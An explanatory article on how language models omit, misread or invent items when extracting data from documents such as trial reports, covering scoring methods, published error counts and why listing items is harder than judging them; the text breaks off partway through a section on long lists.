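# Omission and hallucination in language-model data extraction, and what they mean for human review

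## Extraction errors and how they are counted

Data extraction means putting what a document states into a list, table or form without adding anything. A paralegal does it when copying the renewal date from each of two hundred leases. Medical researchers do it for systematic reviews, which gather the trials on a question and combine their results. Someone has to go through each trial report and record who took part, which treatment they had and how many died. The work is slow, and people make mistakes.

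Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now do much of this copying. The user uploads a document, describes the table they want, and usually has it within a minute. In *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction*, Oami, Okada and colleagues (2026) timed three models from 2024 as they extracted clinical outcomes from trial reports. The models' average times ranged from 19 to 46 seconds per report.

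The resulting table can have omissions, where it leaves out something the document contains, and hallucinations, where it includes something the document does not support. Which of the two is more common and which a human reviewer is likely to catch are separate questions, and a clear answer to either requires a definition of what counts as one error.

### Open lists and fixed forms

Extraction is much older than language models, and its classic form is the template. *Information Extraction*, a chapter in Jurafsky and Martin's textbook on language processing (2025), uses the example of a news story in which United Airlines raises its fares by $6 per round trip and American Airlines matches the increase. The template has four slots: lead airline, amount, effective date and follower. This is a fixed form, a task with a set number of fields chosen before reading the article. The source may not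 contain a value for every field. If no competitor had matched the increase, "follower" should be left blank.

An open list should include every item of a kind, when the number of items isn't known beforehand. In *Padding to k*, Barali and Paudel (2026) gave models a short office email and the instruction "List all the requests." The email contains one request (what percentage of your time will go on a certain project?), but another email might contain five, or none. The instruction doesn't specify the number, so the model must decide what to list and when the list is complete.

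Many real extraction jobs combine fixed forms with open lists. Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues (2026) contrast "needle-in-haystack" tasks with "enumeration" tasks in *ExtractBench*, a test set of 35 PDF documents with answers prepared by hand. Their credit agreements are close to a pure fixed form, with 13 fields to fill from documents that average 137 pages. Their research papers have only 16 fields, but the citations alone can run to more than a hundred entries, so the short form contains a long open list.

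### Four kinds of error

To call anything an error, one needs something to compare the output with. That is the reference standard, the set of items, usually made by people, against which researchers score the output. (People leave things out too, as Parkington, Joseph and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging prompt-driven generative AI for systematic reviews in digital psychiatry*, point out, so a reference standard may itself be incomplete. For now, suppose that it is perfect.)

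Suppose a 20-page drug trial report describes 40 adverse events (unwanted medical occurrences such as nausea or a fall). Someone asks a model to list every event and the number of patients who had it.

An **omission** is an item in the source that is missing from the output. For example, fainting is an omission if it appears in the report but not in the extracted list.

A **hallucination** is an output item with no support in the source, such as seizures in the list when the report never mentions them. Oami and colleagues call this fabricated data. *UNIKIE-BENCH* (2026), which tests models on images of documents, describes a typical case in which a model filled the address field of a fixed form with an address that appears nowhere in the image.

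**Over-inclusion** is the wider term for any output item that does not belong on the list. It covers hallucinations and also real material that nobody asked for, such as the high blood pressure that some patients had before the trial began. In one of Barali and Paudel's conditions for the office email, the schema (the description of the output format) required at least three entries. The model Qwen3.5-9B returned the request, a remark that the accountants realise the answer will be a guess, and "Thanks, Alan". The last two are over-inclusions but not hallucinations, because every word comes from the email.

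A **wrong value** comes from the source, but the model has misread it or attached it to the wrong entity, group or time. For example, the report gives headache in 12 patients, but the list gives 21. In *UNIKIE-BENCH*, a model extracted a tax of 2.32 as 4.32. In medicine, Oami and colleagues' definition of "incorrect data" includes data for the wrong population, outcome, time point, treatment group or analysis set.

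The distinction between a wrong value and a hallucination is less clear than these definitions suggest. The figure 4.32 might not appear anywhere in the document either, and it counts as a misreading only because there is an obvious 2.32 that it could have come from. Studies draw the line differently. Ferguson and colleagues use a mechanical rule for single fields. They record an omission when the reference standard has a value and the output has no such field, and a hallucination when the reference standard is explicitly empty and the output has a value. The rule is easy to apply, but it would count a genuine date copied into a field that should have stayed blank as a hallucination. *Optimizing Data Extraction from Materials Science Literature* (2025) instead splits false positives into seven classes, which include hallucinations, wrong units, and values swapped between two materials. A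 "false positive" in that study may therefore be an invention or a unit error, and readers need the breakdown to know which.

### Why a wrong value counts twice

Most current scoring works item by item. For example, Tan, D'Souza and Auer (2026), in *Diagnosing the Limits of Large Language Models for Structured Scientific Evidence Extraction*, pair each output item with at most one item in the reference standard, and each reference item with at most one output item. A pair counts as a true positive (TP) only if all of its fields match. An unpaired output item is a false positive (FP), and an unpaired reference item is a false negative (FN).

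If the output has "headache, 21 patients" and the reference standard has "headache, 12 patients", the two items do not match. The output item counts as a false positive and the reference item as a false negative, so the model's single mistake is scored as two errors. *What Counts as a Mistake?* (2026), on the scoring of errors in Quranic recitation, states the same rule, that a pair with the wrong label counts as one false positive and one false negative.

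| Error | In the trial report | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | Fainting is in the report, not on the list | 0 | 1 |
| Hallucination | Seizures are on the list, not in the report | 1 | 0 |
| Over-inclusion of real material | An illness from before the trial is on the list | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong value | Headache has 21 patients instead of 12 | 1 | 1 |

The more fields a record has, the more it matters that one wrong field makes the whole record wrong. In Tan and colleagues' most demanding query, each record combines two variables, the statistical method that relates them, any conditions and the size of the effect. If a model gets everything right except the effect size, the record still counts as one false positive and one false negative.

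Ortmann (2022), in *Fine-Grained Error Analysis and Fair Evaluation of Labeled Spans*, objects that this scoring gets the penalties backwards, because it counts an almost correct answer as two errors and an omission as only one. A developer who tunes a system to such a score may end up with a system that skips difficult cases. Ortmann proposes counting a near miss as half a false positive and half a false negative, so that it adds up to one error.

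The number of errors also depends on how strictly the output must match the reference standard. Tan and colleagues score everything at three levels of strictness. Suppose the reference standard gives the study population as "children" and the output gives "children aged 5–18 years". This answer counts as two errors at the strict level but is correct at the other two, because it identifies the right population and only adds detail.

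### Precision, recall and F1

Three measures summarise these counts. Precision is the share of output items that are correct. Recall is the share of true items in the source that appear in the output. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, an average that stays close to the lower figure when the two are far apart.

Precision = TP / (TP + FP)

Recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2 × Precision × Recall / (Precision + Recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

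Back to the trial report with its 40 adverse events. The model returns 34 items, of which 33 are right. The remaining item is an event that the report does not mention. So there are 33 true positives, 1 false positive and 7 false negatives, and:

- precision is 33/34, or 97.1%;
- recall is 33/40, or 82.5%;
- F1 is 66/74, or 0.89.

There are seven omissions to one false item, and the ratio can be higher in real systems. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026) describes a pipeline that collects results from research papers and rejects any result that is in doubt. On ten papers, the pipeline reached 99.2% precision and 63.9% recall.

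An F1 of 0.89 does not show whether a model made more omissions or more false entries, because the second form of the formula adds false positives and false negatives together. If a different report had 34 adverse events and a model returned 40 items, 33 of them correct, the model would have made seven false entries and one omission. This is the reverse of the running example, but the F1 is also 66/74.

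Precision and recall separate the two directions of error, but they do not separate omissions from wrong values. In the running example, the one false item is an invention, so all seven false negatives are omissions. If the false item had instead been the headache with a wrong count of 21 patients, the counts would still be 33, 1 and 7, and all three scores would be the same. However, only six events would be absent from the list, because the seventh false negative would be the headache itself. Ortmann's half-and-half counting would then give 98.5% precision, 83.5% recall and an F1 of 0.90.

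Fixed forms, unlike open lists, raise the question of how to score a field that is correctly left blank. *MUC-5 Evaluation Metrics*, by Chinchor and Sundheim, sets out the scoring for the fifth of the Message Understanding Conferences, a series of evaluations that the US government organised. It calls such fields "noncommittal" and leaves them out of the metrics, because a system may leave a field blank either by correctly finding nothing to enter or by failing to extract anything. A weak system that leaves most of the form empty will therefore be "right" about many empty fields. The paper reports that counting these blanks as correct in the fifth conference's main error measure would change the rankings of all 17 systems from the fourth conference on one of that conference's two test sets.

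Some studies use different measures for different fields. For fields that can take several labels from a fixed set, *SciLitBench* (2026), a benchmark for literature reviews, divides the number of labels that the output and the reference standard share by the number that appear in either. For open-ended fields, such as a paper's limitations, it uses versions of precision and recall, and a missing item lowers recall.

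### Error share and error rate

People often confuse two statistics about omission, partly because both are percentages. The error share is the proportion of all errors that are omissions, which in the running example is 7 out of 8, or 87.5%. The omission rate is the number of omissions per true item, which here is 7 out of 40, or 17.5%. Someone who mistakes the error share for the omission rate will think the model missed nearly all the events.

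The omission share also doesn't measure how good the model is. A better model that finds 39 of the 40 events and adds nothing false has an omission share of 100% but an omission rate of 2.5%.

Oami and colleagues' results for clinical outcomes show the same thing with real data. In the first session, with the original prompt, missing data made up 26 of the 31 errors of Claude 3 Sonnet and 62 of the 77 errors of ChatGPT-4o. The shares are close, at 84% and 81%. But each model had the same 208 cells to fill, so the rates are 12.5% and 29.8%, and ChatGPT-4o left out more than twice as much. (These are rates per cell. If the reports had no answer for some cells, the rates per true item would be higher.)

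Changes in a share are just as hard to interpret. *ConstructCIE* (2026), a dataset for extracting causes from accounts of construction accidents, includes a breakdown of errors for the small model Llama3.2-3B. Hallucinations were 87.4% of its errors under one extraction strategy and 28.8% under another. The lower share may well reflect a real improvement, but a rate is needed to confirm it, because a share also falls when other errors increase. For example, 87 hallucinations are 87% of 100 errors but about 29% of 300.

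Chinchor and Sundheim already had separate rates for missing and spurious items. Undergeneration is the number of missing items divided by the number the system should have produced, and overgeneration is the number of spurious items divided by the number it did produce. In the running example, undergeneration is 7/40, or 17.5%, and overgeneration is 1/34, or 2.9%. The denominators differ because only items in the source can be omitted and only items in the output can be spurious.

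That difference also affects human checkers. In *Retrieval, not hallucinations, will be the limiting factor*, Roberts, Bedrick and colleagues (2026) treat hallucinations as errors of precision and omissions as errors of recall, and note that a link to the source helps with hallucinations but not with omissions. A checker can compare each of the 34 items with the trial report and find the one that is not there, but this won't reveal the seven missing events because they are not on the list.

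## How often models omit and how often they invent

A finished systematic review is useful for counting extraction errors because people have already extracted the data from its trials by hand. Oami and colleagues used the 36 studies behind five questions in Japan's 2024 guidelines on sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In each session, they asked ChatGPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to fill 504 cells of background data (14 per study, such as study design and eligibility criteria) and 208 cells of clinical outcomes, such as deaths. Two reviewers compared the results with the human extraction, and the team corrected the human extraction when the comparison revealed a mistake in it.

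These models date from 2024, so their error rates are out of date. The study is still useful because the reviewers counted missing, incorrect and fabricated data separately, and the pattern of errors was quite different for the two kinds of data.

### Outcome figures mostly go missing

In the first session, with the original prompt, the three models made 251 errors in the outcome cells. Of these, 224 (89%) were omissions, 17 were incorrect values and 5 were fabrications. More than half of the omissions came from Gemini 1.5 Pro, which left out 136 of the 208 cells, but most of the other two models' errors were also omissions.

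A "self-reflection" prompt, which told the model to find problems in its previous answer and improve it, had mixed effects. Gemini's omissions fell from 136 to 73, while ChatGPT-4o's rose from 62 to 77 and Claude's from 26 to 41. Some of this may be chance, because when Oami and colleagues repeated the extraction weeks later, only 45% to 66% of the outcome cells, depending on the model, matched across sessions.

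Omissions also made up most of the errors in a larger benchmark. Li, Mathrani and Susnjak (2025), in *What Level of Automation is "Good Enough"?*, tested GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok-3 on 58 trials from six published meta-analyses (reviews that statistically pool the results of several trials). Of the 22,196 errors they counted, 19,470 (88%) were missing fields. The total appears to cover every model and prompt, so the same hard-to-find value may be counted several times.

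With a generic prompt, the models extracted statistical results (means, confidence intervals, dropouts and so on) with 86% to 94% precision and 21% to 45% recall. GPT-4o-mini, the weakest on both measures, returned about a fifth of the figures it should have, and most of the figures it returned were right.

The prompt was partly responsible for the omissions. The reference standard contained only the measurements that the original meta-analyses had used, and the generic prompt didn't specify them. Li and colleagues then wrote customised prompts that named the outcomes they wanted, such as bone density at the hip and spine. With these prompts, recall on statistical results rose from 45% to 76% for Gemini, from 39% to 70% for Grok and from 21% to 38% for GPT-4o-mini. Across all types of data, the customised prompts raised recall by an average of 14.8 percentage points and lowered precision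 by 0.8 points. Merging the three models' answers raised recall by 5.9 points, and self-reflection raised it by only 1.8.

So some of the 19,470 omissions were probably values that nobody had clearly asked for. But even with the outcomes named in the prompt, every model's recall on statistical results stayed well below its precision.

### Wrong values are common in descriptive data

In the sepsis studies' background data, omissions did not always outnumber incorrect entries. With the original prompt, the three models made 74 omissions, 64 incorrect entries, 14 fabrications and 12 errors that fitted none of these classes. Claude 3 Sonnet made more incorrect entries than omissions (17 to 15), as did Gemini 1.5 Pro (26 to 13). Both did so again with the self-reflection prompt, Claude by 15 to 10 and Gemini by 21 to 15. Omissions outnumbered incorrect entries in the other 14 of the study's 18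 combinations of model, prompt and data type.

Gemini's background data with the original prompt also had the most fabrications of any combination. It had 11, almost as many as its 13 omissions, but only about 2% of the 504 cells.

The grading may explain part of the contrast. Oami and colleagues counted a background cell as error-free if roughly 80% of its information was correct and complete, because much of it was descriptive, but they made no such allowance for outcome cells. A model could therefore omit one item from a long list of eligibility criteria without the cell being counted as an error.

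Wrong values outnumbered missing ones by a wider margin in *Evaluation of the Use of ChatGPT in Data Extraction*, a study that Martin, Roussi and colleagues presented at a 2025 conference of ISPOR, a society for health economics and outcomes research. They asked ChatGPT 4.0 for study methods and baseline characteristics, much the same material as the sepsis background cells. The model's data were incorrect in 17.5% of instances, missing in 9.7%, fabricated in 1.2% and unclear in 0.9%.

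All of these extractions come from only four documents. Martin and colleagues ran the same prompt on them three times a day for a week, and then daily for four weeks, so one item that is hard to extract from one document can produce dozens of errors. The full citation, for example, was correct in at most a third of runs for any of the documents. The study is good evidence that wrong values can outnumber omissions, but the ratio of almost two to one could easily change with four other documents.

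### Questions that call for judgement

Some extraction questions have no single right answer, which makes errors harder to classify. In *Hallucination vs interpretation*, Long, Boscardin and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o answer 17 questions about each of 187 papers from a scoping review, which maps the research on a topic. Some questions were simple, such as the country of the study, while others required an opinion, such as how much a study's use of AI had changed a teaching task.

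Out of 3,179 answers, GPT-4o made 48 serious errors (1.5%), none of which involved claiming that a paper stated something it did not. The human extractors made 139 serious errors (4.4%), including false statements about the papers but only one outright omission. Long and colleagues suggest that the model withheld an answer when it was uncertain, whereas people chose a category that seemed plausible.

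They also describe the model's errors as mostly omissions, but their breakdown doesn't show whether this is right. Only 3 of the 48 errors are plain omissions, and 9 are wrong classifications. The other 36 come from questions where the count combines the two, such as "wrong stage of education" with "no stage given". Another 135 of GPT-4o's answers had less serious faults. Many of these, such as naming only some of the countries where a study took place, would be omissions if each detail counted as an item.

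The finding of no false statements also needs some caution. Long and colleagues used another model, GPT-5-mini, to check answers against the papers, but only where GPT-4o and the human extractors disagreed. The count would therefore exclude any hallucination that GPT-5-mini overlooked or that matched a human error.

*Artificial intelligence can match domain experts in evidence extraction and critical appraisal* (2026) tested four models from 2025 on 24 papers about a possible link between a virus and breast cancer. Three experts answered the same questions about each paper. For 75 free-text answers per model, the researchers merged the three experts' answers into one reference answer and recorded what the model had left out or got wrong.

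The two larger models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had no hallucinations or misreadings in these answers, but they had omissions in 67 and 68 of the 75 answers, respectively. The smaller GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash had omissions in 66 and 64 answers, and hallucinations or misreadings in 7 and 2. Most of these nine errors were misunderstandings of laboratory methods or tables rather than pure inventions. Using a larger model seems to have reduced false content but not omissions, although nine errors are a small basis for that conclusion.

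About 90% of the models' answers omitted something, but they were judged against the combined notes of three experts, which is a very high standard. A single expert would probably have fallen short of it too, since the experts' answers overlapped with each other no more than with the models' answers. Most of the omissions were minor. The models also included accurate material that all three experts had left out, in 51 to 62 of the 75 answers.

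The larger models did report false findings in a separate task, where they had to find contradictions within a paper. GPT-5 reported two contradictions that it had invented or misread, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reported one. Omission was still the bigger problem. Of the 13 contradictions a human evaluator had found, GPT-5 found only one when given the full papers and 12 when given just the relevant passages.

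### Newer models

Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues (2026) tested two more recent models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, in *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews using GPT‐5.2 and Google Gemini*. Both models now have successors, but they are well ahead of the 2024 models. The test covered 48 fields in each of eight studies of repeat knee-ligament surgery in children and adolescents, for a total of 384 fields.

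When the results for the separate studies are added up, GPT-5.2 filled 328 fields correctly (85%), 31 partly correctly and 25 incorrectly. Gemini 3 Pro filled 326 correctly, 37 partly correctly and 21 incorrectly. A partly correct answer usually lacked a detail, such as the range that went with an average age or one of several graft types. The standard was strict, because a field counted as correct only if it had every average and measure of spread that the study reported. The reviewers in the sepsis study might well have accepted many of these partly correct answers if they had been background data.

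The study's "incorrect" category combines misreadings and hallucinations, so it gives no separate hallucination rate. The study also covers only eight papers, and one of them supplied 11 of the 28 fields in which both models were partly correct.

The two models tended to fail on the same fields. Of the 56 fields that GPT-5.2 did not get fully right, Gemini 3 Pro also fell short on 45. At least one model was fully correct in 339 fields, or 88.3%. (The paper's headline figure is 95.1%, but its own table does not add up to that.)

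*Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026), a protocol posted in June, describes a larger planned test. It will compare Claude Sonnet 4.6 plus a human verifier with people working alone, using 4,400 independent data elements from 100 trials in children.

### The figures together

The table gives each type of error as a share of all errors, except in the last three rows, where the studies' error categories make this impossible. The sepsis figures are for the original prompt in the first session.

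| Study | Data and model | Errors | Omission | Wrong value | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oami and colleagues | Background, ChatGPT-4o | 79 | 58% | 27% | 3% |
| | Background, Claude 3 Sonnet | 33 | 45% | 52% | 3% |
| | Background, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 52 | 25% | 50% | 21% |
| | Outcomes, ChatGPT-4o | 77 | 81% | 14% | 3% |
| | Outcomes, Claude 3 Sonnet | 31 | 84% | 3% | 6% |
| | Outcomes, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 143 | 95% | 3% | 1% |
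| Li and colleagues | Trial data, three models | 22,196 | 88% | 12%, with any hallucinations | Not separate |
| Martin and colleagues | Methods and baseline data, ChatGPT 4.0 | 29.3% of instances | 33% | 60% | 4% |
| Vivekanantha and colleagues | Surgical studies, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro | 114 | 60% (partly correct answers) | 40%, with any hallucinations | Not separate |
| Long and colleagues | Scoping review, GPT-4o | 48 serious | 48, with misclassifications | Not separate | 0 |
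| *Artificial intelligence can match domain experts in evidence extraction and critical appraisal* | Free text, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not totalled | In 135 of 150 answers | 0 | 0 |
| | Free text, GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash | Not totalled | In 130 of 150 answers | In 9 of 150 answers, with hallucinations | Not separate |

Hallucination is rare wherever the researchers counted it separately. The one large share, 21%, comes from 11 entries. It is less clear that omission is the main error, because that depends on how wrong values are classified.

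### Where to count wrong values

Suppose an output has O omissions, W wrong values and H hallucinations, and no over-inclusion of real material. In item-by-item scoring, each wrong value counts once on each side:

False negatives = O + W

False positives = H + W

False negatives − false positives = O − H

Wrong values add equally to false negatives and false positives, so false negatives outnumber false positives whenever omissions outnumber hallucinations. By this test, omission is more common than hallucination for every model and prompt in the sepsis study, although the margin is only 13 to 11 for Gemini's background data. It is also more common in the ISPOR study, by 9.7% to 1.2%.

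Li and colleagues counted wrong values only as hallucinations, a label they gave to every error that wasn't a missing field. Their examples look more like misreadings, such as a control group recorded as 32 people instead of 17. Gemini scored the extractions using only the extracted and reference values. Without the trial report, this scoring couldn't separate misreadings from inventions.

The protocol for Claude Sonnet 4.6 does the opposite. It counts data that the model extracted incorrectly as false negatives, so wrong values lower recall but not precision.

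Whether wrong values are grouped with hallucinations or with omissions can reverse a study's conclusion. Martin and colleagues found false content in 18.7% of instances and omissions in 9.7% if wrong values are grouped with hallucinations. Grouping them with omissions instead lowers false content to 1.2% and raises omissions to 27.2%. In the sepsis study's background data, the same change turns a near tie of 74 omissions and 78 wrong or fabricated entries into 138 omitted or wrong entries and 14 fabricated ones. In its outcome data, omissions lead under both methods, by 224 to 22 under the first and 241 to 5 under the second.

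Omission is therefore the main error for outcome figures, however one counts. For descriptive data, these studies show at most that models omit more than they invent. For human review, wrong values belong with hallucinations because both appear in the output, where a reviewer can check them.

The low hallucination rates also don't apply to every extraction task. Reviewers had selected most of these documents as relevant to their questions, so most fields presumably had an answer. On forms where many fields should stay blank, hallucinations can outnumber omissions.

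### People and clinical notes

People also miss items when they extract data without a language model. Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*, compared two ways of extracting 9,341 data elements during six real systematic reviews. In one, versions of Claude from 2.1 to 3.5 Sonnet extracted the data and a person verified it. In the other, people did all the work. Missed items were the most common error in both. Recall was 89.4% with Claude and 86.5% without it, and precision was about 99% in both.

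This differs from the scoping review, where the human extractors hardly ever left out a whole answer, perhaps because the tasks were different. Many of the scoping review's questions offered a set of categories, and an extractor can easily pick one even when the paper is vague. A trial's figures are either reported or not, and a tired reader can miss them.

Audits also find many omissions in clinical notes written by ambient scribes, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's note. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites three audits, led by Biro, Anderson and Kernberg, in which omissions made up between 54% and 86.3% of all errors.

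These figures are for summarising, which is a different task from extraction. A note should be shorter than the conversation, so an auditor has to decide which of the missing facts belonged in it, and a stricter auditor will find more omissions. Scribes also invent things. Fox and colleagues describe a related audit in which two of three commercial products wrote up physical examinations for telephone consultations.

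Clinicians' own notes have a similar pattern. Fox and colleagues compared 53 clinician-written notes with transcripts of the same consultations and found 1,030 discrepancies, 574 (56%) of them missing facts. The lower end of the range in the three audits may therefore be normal for clinical notes, whether a clinician or a model writes them.

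## Why models leave out true items

Suppose the 20-page drug trial report mentions fainting only once, in a sentence on page 14. Fainting will appear on the model's list only if several steps succeed. Software has to convert page 14 into a form the model can read. If the system searches the document instead of reading all of it, the search has to return that passage. The model then has to classify fainting as an adverse event, treat the sentence as clear enough to report, and add fainting before ending the list.

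Each stage works only with what the previous one passed on, so small losses compound. If parsing keeps 98% of the events, retrieval and recognition keep 90% each, and the decisions to report an item and to continue the list keep 95% each, the output will contain about 72% of the events (0.98 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.95), or about 29 of the 40. These percentages are made up, but researchers have measured losses at every stage.

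### Parsing and retrieval

Parsing means converting a file into text or images that a model can use. Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues (2026) tested 14 extraction systems on 370 business documents, using a benchmark called *ExtractBench* that is separate from the one of the same name by Ferguson and colleagues. Some systems did worse on particular kinds of page. The coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, had an F1 of 93% on scanned pages but 81% on rotated or image-only ones. Reducto Deep Extract, a commercial service, showed the reverse, with 81% on scanned pages and 94% on rotated or image-only ones. F1 combines all errors, so part of each drop may come from misreading rather than omission. Tables that run over a page break pose a more specific risk of omission, because a system may drop the continuation.

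Sometimes a model misses every item in a document because the file is too long for the interface. When Ferguson and colleagues ran their tests, Anthropic's interface limited PDFs to 100 pages, so Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned nothing for any of the ten credit agreements.

Retrieval is the search step that some systems run before the model reads anything. A patient's medical record may be too long to give to a model all at once, so clinical tools often search it and pass on only the passages that seem relevant. Roberts and colleagues point out that an item can then go missing because the search never returns it or because the model receives it and leaves it out. The output looks the same in both cases.

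Searching gets harder as the collection grows. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) includes a stress test in which every query has exactly two right documents. The best method put 34% of the right documents in its top two results when there were 46 documents to search, but only 9% when there were 10,000. Because the test is deliberately hard, the decline matters more than the individual percentages.

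In an opinion article, Roberts and colleagues predict that retrieval will become the main limit on clinical tools, because language models are improving faster than search. They know of no large study of the harm omissions cause in these tools. They acknowledge that longer context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once) should help. A single trial report already fits, so a system can read the whole report instead of searching it.

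### Recognising an item in the text

A model can miss an item even when its input includes the right page. *Linguistic Blind Spots in Clinical Decision Extraction* (2026) measured how often a model found the passages in clinical text that record a decision. Overall recall was 48%, but it varied greatly with writing style. Recall was 58% in telegraphic passages, which had the fewest common words such as "the" and "of", and 24% in the most narrative passages. It was also lower for passages with hedging (37%, against 48% without) and negation (40%, against 49% without).

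So in the trial report, a model should find "Syncope: 3 patients" in a table more easily than "one participant may have briefly lost consciousness on the stairs". The evidence is only correlational, though, and narrative passages may differ from telegraphic ones in other ways, such as the kind of decision they describe.

Many of the misses were also partial matches. When the researchers accepted any passage that overlapped substantially with the reference, overall recall rose from 48% to 71%. In those extra cases, the model had found the decision but started or ended the passage in a different place.

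Document length seems to matter too, but the evidence is mixed. *Audit, Alignment, and Optimization of LM-Powered Subroutines* (2025) describes a system that extracts quotations from public comments. The system's recall fell as the comments got longer. The researchers suggest that models overlook relevant text in long inputs. They also note that some human experts had selected long continuous passages, which lowers the system's measured recall even when the system captures the main point.

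When the items are easy to recognise, even small models can list them from a fairly long text. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) hid between one and ten records, each a city with a score, in passages of about 10,000 tokens (words or parts of words), which is probably over ten pages. The models had to list every record exactly once, in order, and give the correct total. Qwen3-8B did so in 297 of 300 cases and Gemma-4-E4B in 229. Some of Gemma's 71 failures may not be omissions, because a wrong total or a formatting mistake also counted as a failure.

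The four models that could open Ferguson and colleagues' long credit agreements filled 81% to 87% of the fields correctly. This is further evidence that models can handle a long document when they have to extract only a few specific items. Open lists are harder, partly because of how a model writes them.

### Writing a list, one item at a time

A language model writes its answer token by token, and each token depends on everything before it. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, describe a list as the result of two kinds of choice: what to emit next and when to stop. For a list with the items e₁ to eₖ, the probability is:

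P(list) = P(e₁) × P(e₂ | e₁) × … × P(eₖ | e₁, …, eₖ₋₁) × P(stop | e₁, …, eₖ)

The vertical bar means "given", and every term also depends on the instruction and the document. In the running example, the model might write "headache", then "nausea" given that headache is already on the list, then "rash" given both. After each item it either continues or stops. The model omits fainting if it stops before writing it.

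Even a small chance of stopping too early matters when the list is long. If the chance were 1% after every item, the model would finish a 40-item list 68% of the time (0.99³⁹) but a 400-item list only 2% of the time.

*Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* (2026) argues that a model listing items in one pass has no principled way to determine whether the list is complete, so it will miss some items and repeat others even with no limit on length. As a remedy, the paper proposes a separate program that works through a fixed outline and has the model answer one part at a time.

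Chen and colleagues tested whether listing items is harder for a model than recognising them. Each of their 240 main tests used 15 English words and one of four rules: the word has a double letter, has at least eight letters, contains "th", or ends in "s". In the listing task, the model saw all 15 words and wrote out the ones that fit the rule. In the judging task, it answered yes or no about one word at a time. A short program can work out the right answers, so the reference standard is complete.

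The table gives F1 scores for the Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion (3B) to 72 billion (72B) parameters. All of them answered without reasoning first.

| Model | Listing the words | Judging each word | Writing the rule as code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.259 | 0.599 | 0.999 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.405 | 0.657 | 0.978 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.475 | 0.761 | 0.999 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.483 | 0.769 | Not tested |

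Models of every size did better at judging than at listing. Larger models were better at both, but the gap was still 0.29 at 72B. Other model families also did better at judging, with gaps from 0.04 for Mistral-7B to 0.34 for Phi-4.

Spelling rules are difficult for language models, which process text in chunks of several letters, and even the judging scores are far from perfect. Chen and colleagues therefore repeated the test with whole numbers and rules such as "divisible by 3". Judging was almost perfect, with an F1 of 0.94 to 1.00, but listing reached only 0.66 to 0.79.

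### What closes the gap

The last column of the table comes from a control in which the models wrote the rule as a short Python function, which the researchers then ran on the 15 words. The near-perfect scores show that the models understood the task. They had trouble applying a rule to 15 words and writing out the result in one go.

Another control gave the models a form with all 15 words to mark true or false, so they no longer had to choose which words to copy or when to stop. Compared with a free list under the same conditions, F1 rose from 0.21 to 0.30 for the 3B model, from 0.34 to 0.36 for the 7B model and from 0.40 to 0.53 for the 14B model. All three models still scored at least 0.23 below their judging scores, which suggests that copying and stopping are not the whole problem.

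For the largest model, a similar format did close the gap between listing words and judging them separately. When the 72B model gave a yes or no for all 15 words in a single reply, its F1 was 0.71, compared with 0.72 for separate judgments and 0.48 for free lists in the same comparison. So this model could judge 15 words at once about as well as one at a time, as long as it had to give an answer for each.

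Reasoning before answering also helps. Without it, GPT-5.1 had an F1 of 0.673 on listing and 0.932 on judging. With a low level of reasoning, its listing F1 rose to 0.976, and the remaining gap between listing and judging, 0.008, was too small to distinguish from zero. Claude Opus 4.8's listing F1 rose from 0.881 to 0.964. Chen and colleagues attribute these gains to the model being able to go through the words one by one in its reasoning before it writes the list.

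This is a large exception, especially since some newer models always reason. (Chen and colleagues left out Gemini 3 because its interface has no way to turn reasoning off.) But it may hold only where there is a clear rule to follow. The same researchers also had models write test suites, sets of checks that decide whether a computer program works. The model has to work out from a description which programs should pass. With reasoning, Claude Opus 4.8's F1 rose from 0.65 to 0.86, still below its 0.96 for judging programs one at a time. GPT-5.1's F1 fell from 0.56 to 0.48, which may be due to chance.

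Extraction tasks vary in the same way. "List every date in this contract" is close to a mechanical rule, so I expect reasoning to help a great deal.

 

"List every obligation on the tenant" requires a judgement about each sentence, and the list of candidates is not there to begin with.

### Limits of the word-list tests

These are short, artificial lists. The model is given all 15 candidates in a row, whereas in a trial report it has to find them first, and there may be 40 spread over 20 pages. Most of the models are also small or old by current standards.

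Chen and colleagues compared the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B with its base version, which has had no training in following instructions. The right answer had 4.89 words on average, but the base model listed 8.50 and the ordinary version, in its usual chat format, listed 5.49. A list longer than the right answer must have more false items than missing true ones, so over-inclusion was the more common error for both models. This also doesn't fit the simple explanation that models stop too early.

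The models still omitted many words. At that length, the ordinary version had an F1 of 0.42, which means that it found roughly two of the five words it should have listed, and most of the words it did list were wrong. The 3B model had a different problem. Of the words it wrote, 42% were not among the 15 it had just read, compared with 1% for the 14B model.

Some omissions are random, and the model might include the missing item on another try. In 16 attempts at the same list, with some randomness in its output, the 72B model included 84% of the right words at least once, compared with 54% in a single attempt.

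The tests are therefore good evidence that a model can recognise an item and still fail to list it, but weak evidence about how often this happens in real documents or which type of error will be more common there.

### Long lists in real documents

When documents are long, it is much clearer that the errors are omissions. In Zhang and colleagues' scoring, a wrong value lowers both precision and recall, so only missing or extra records can make the two differ.

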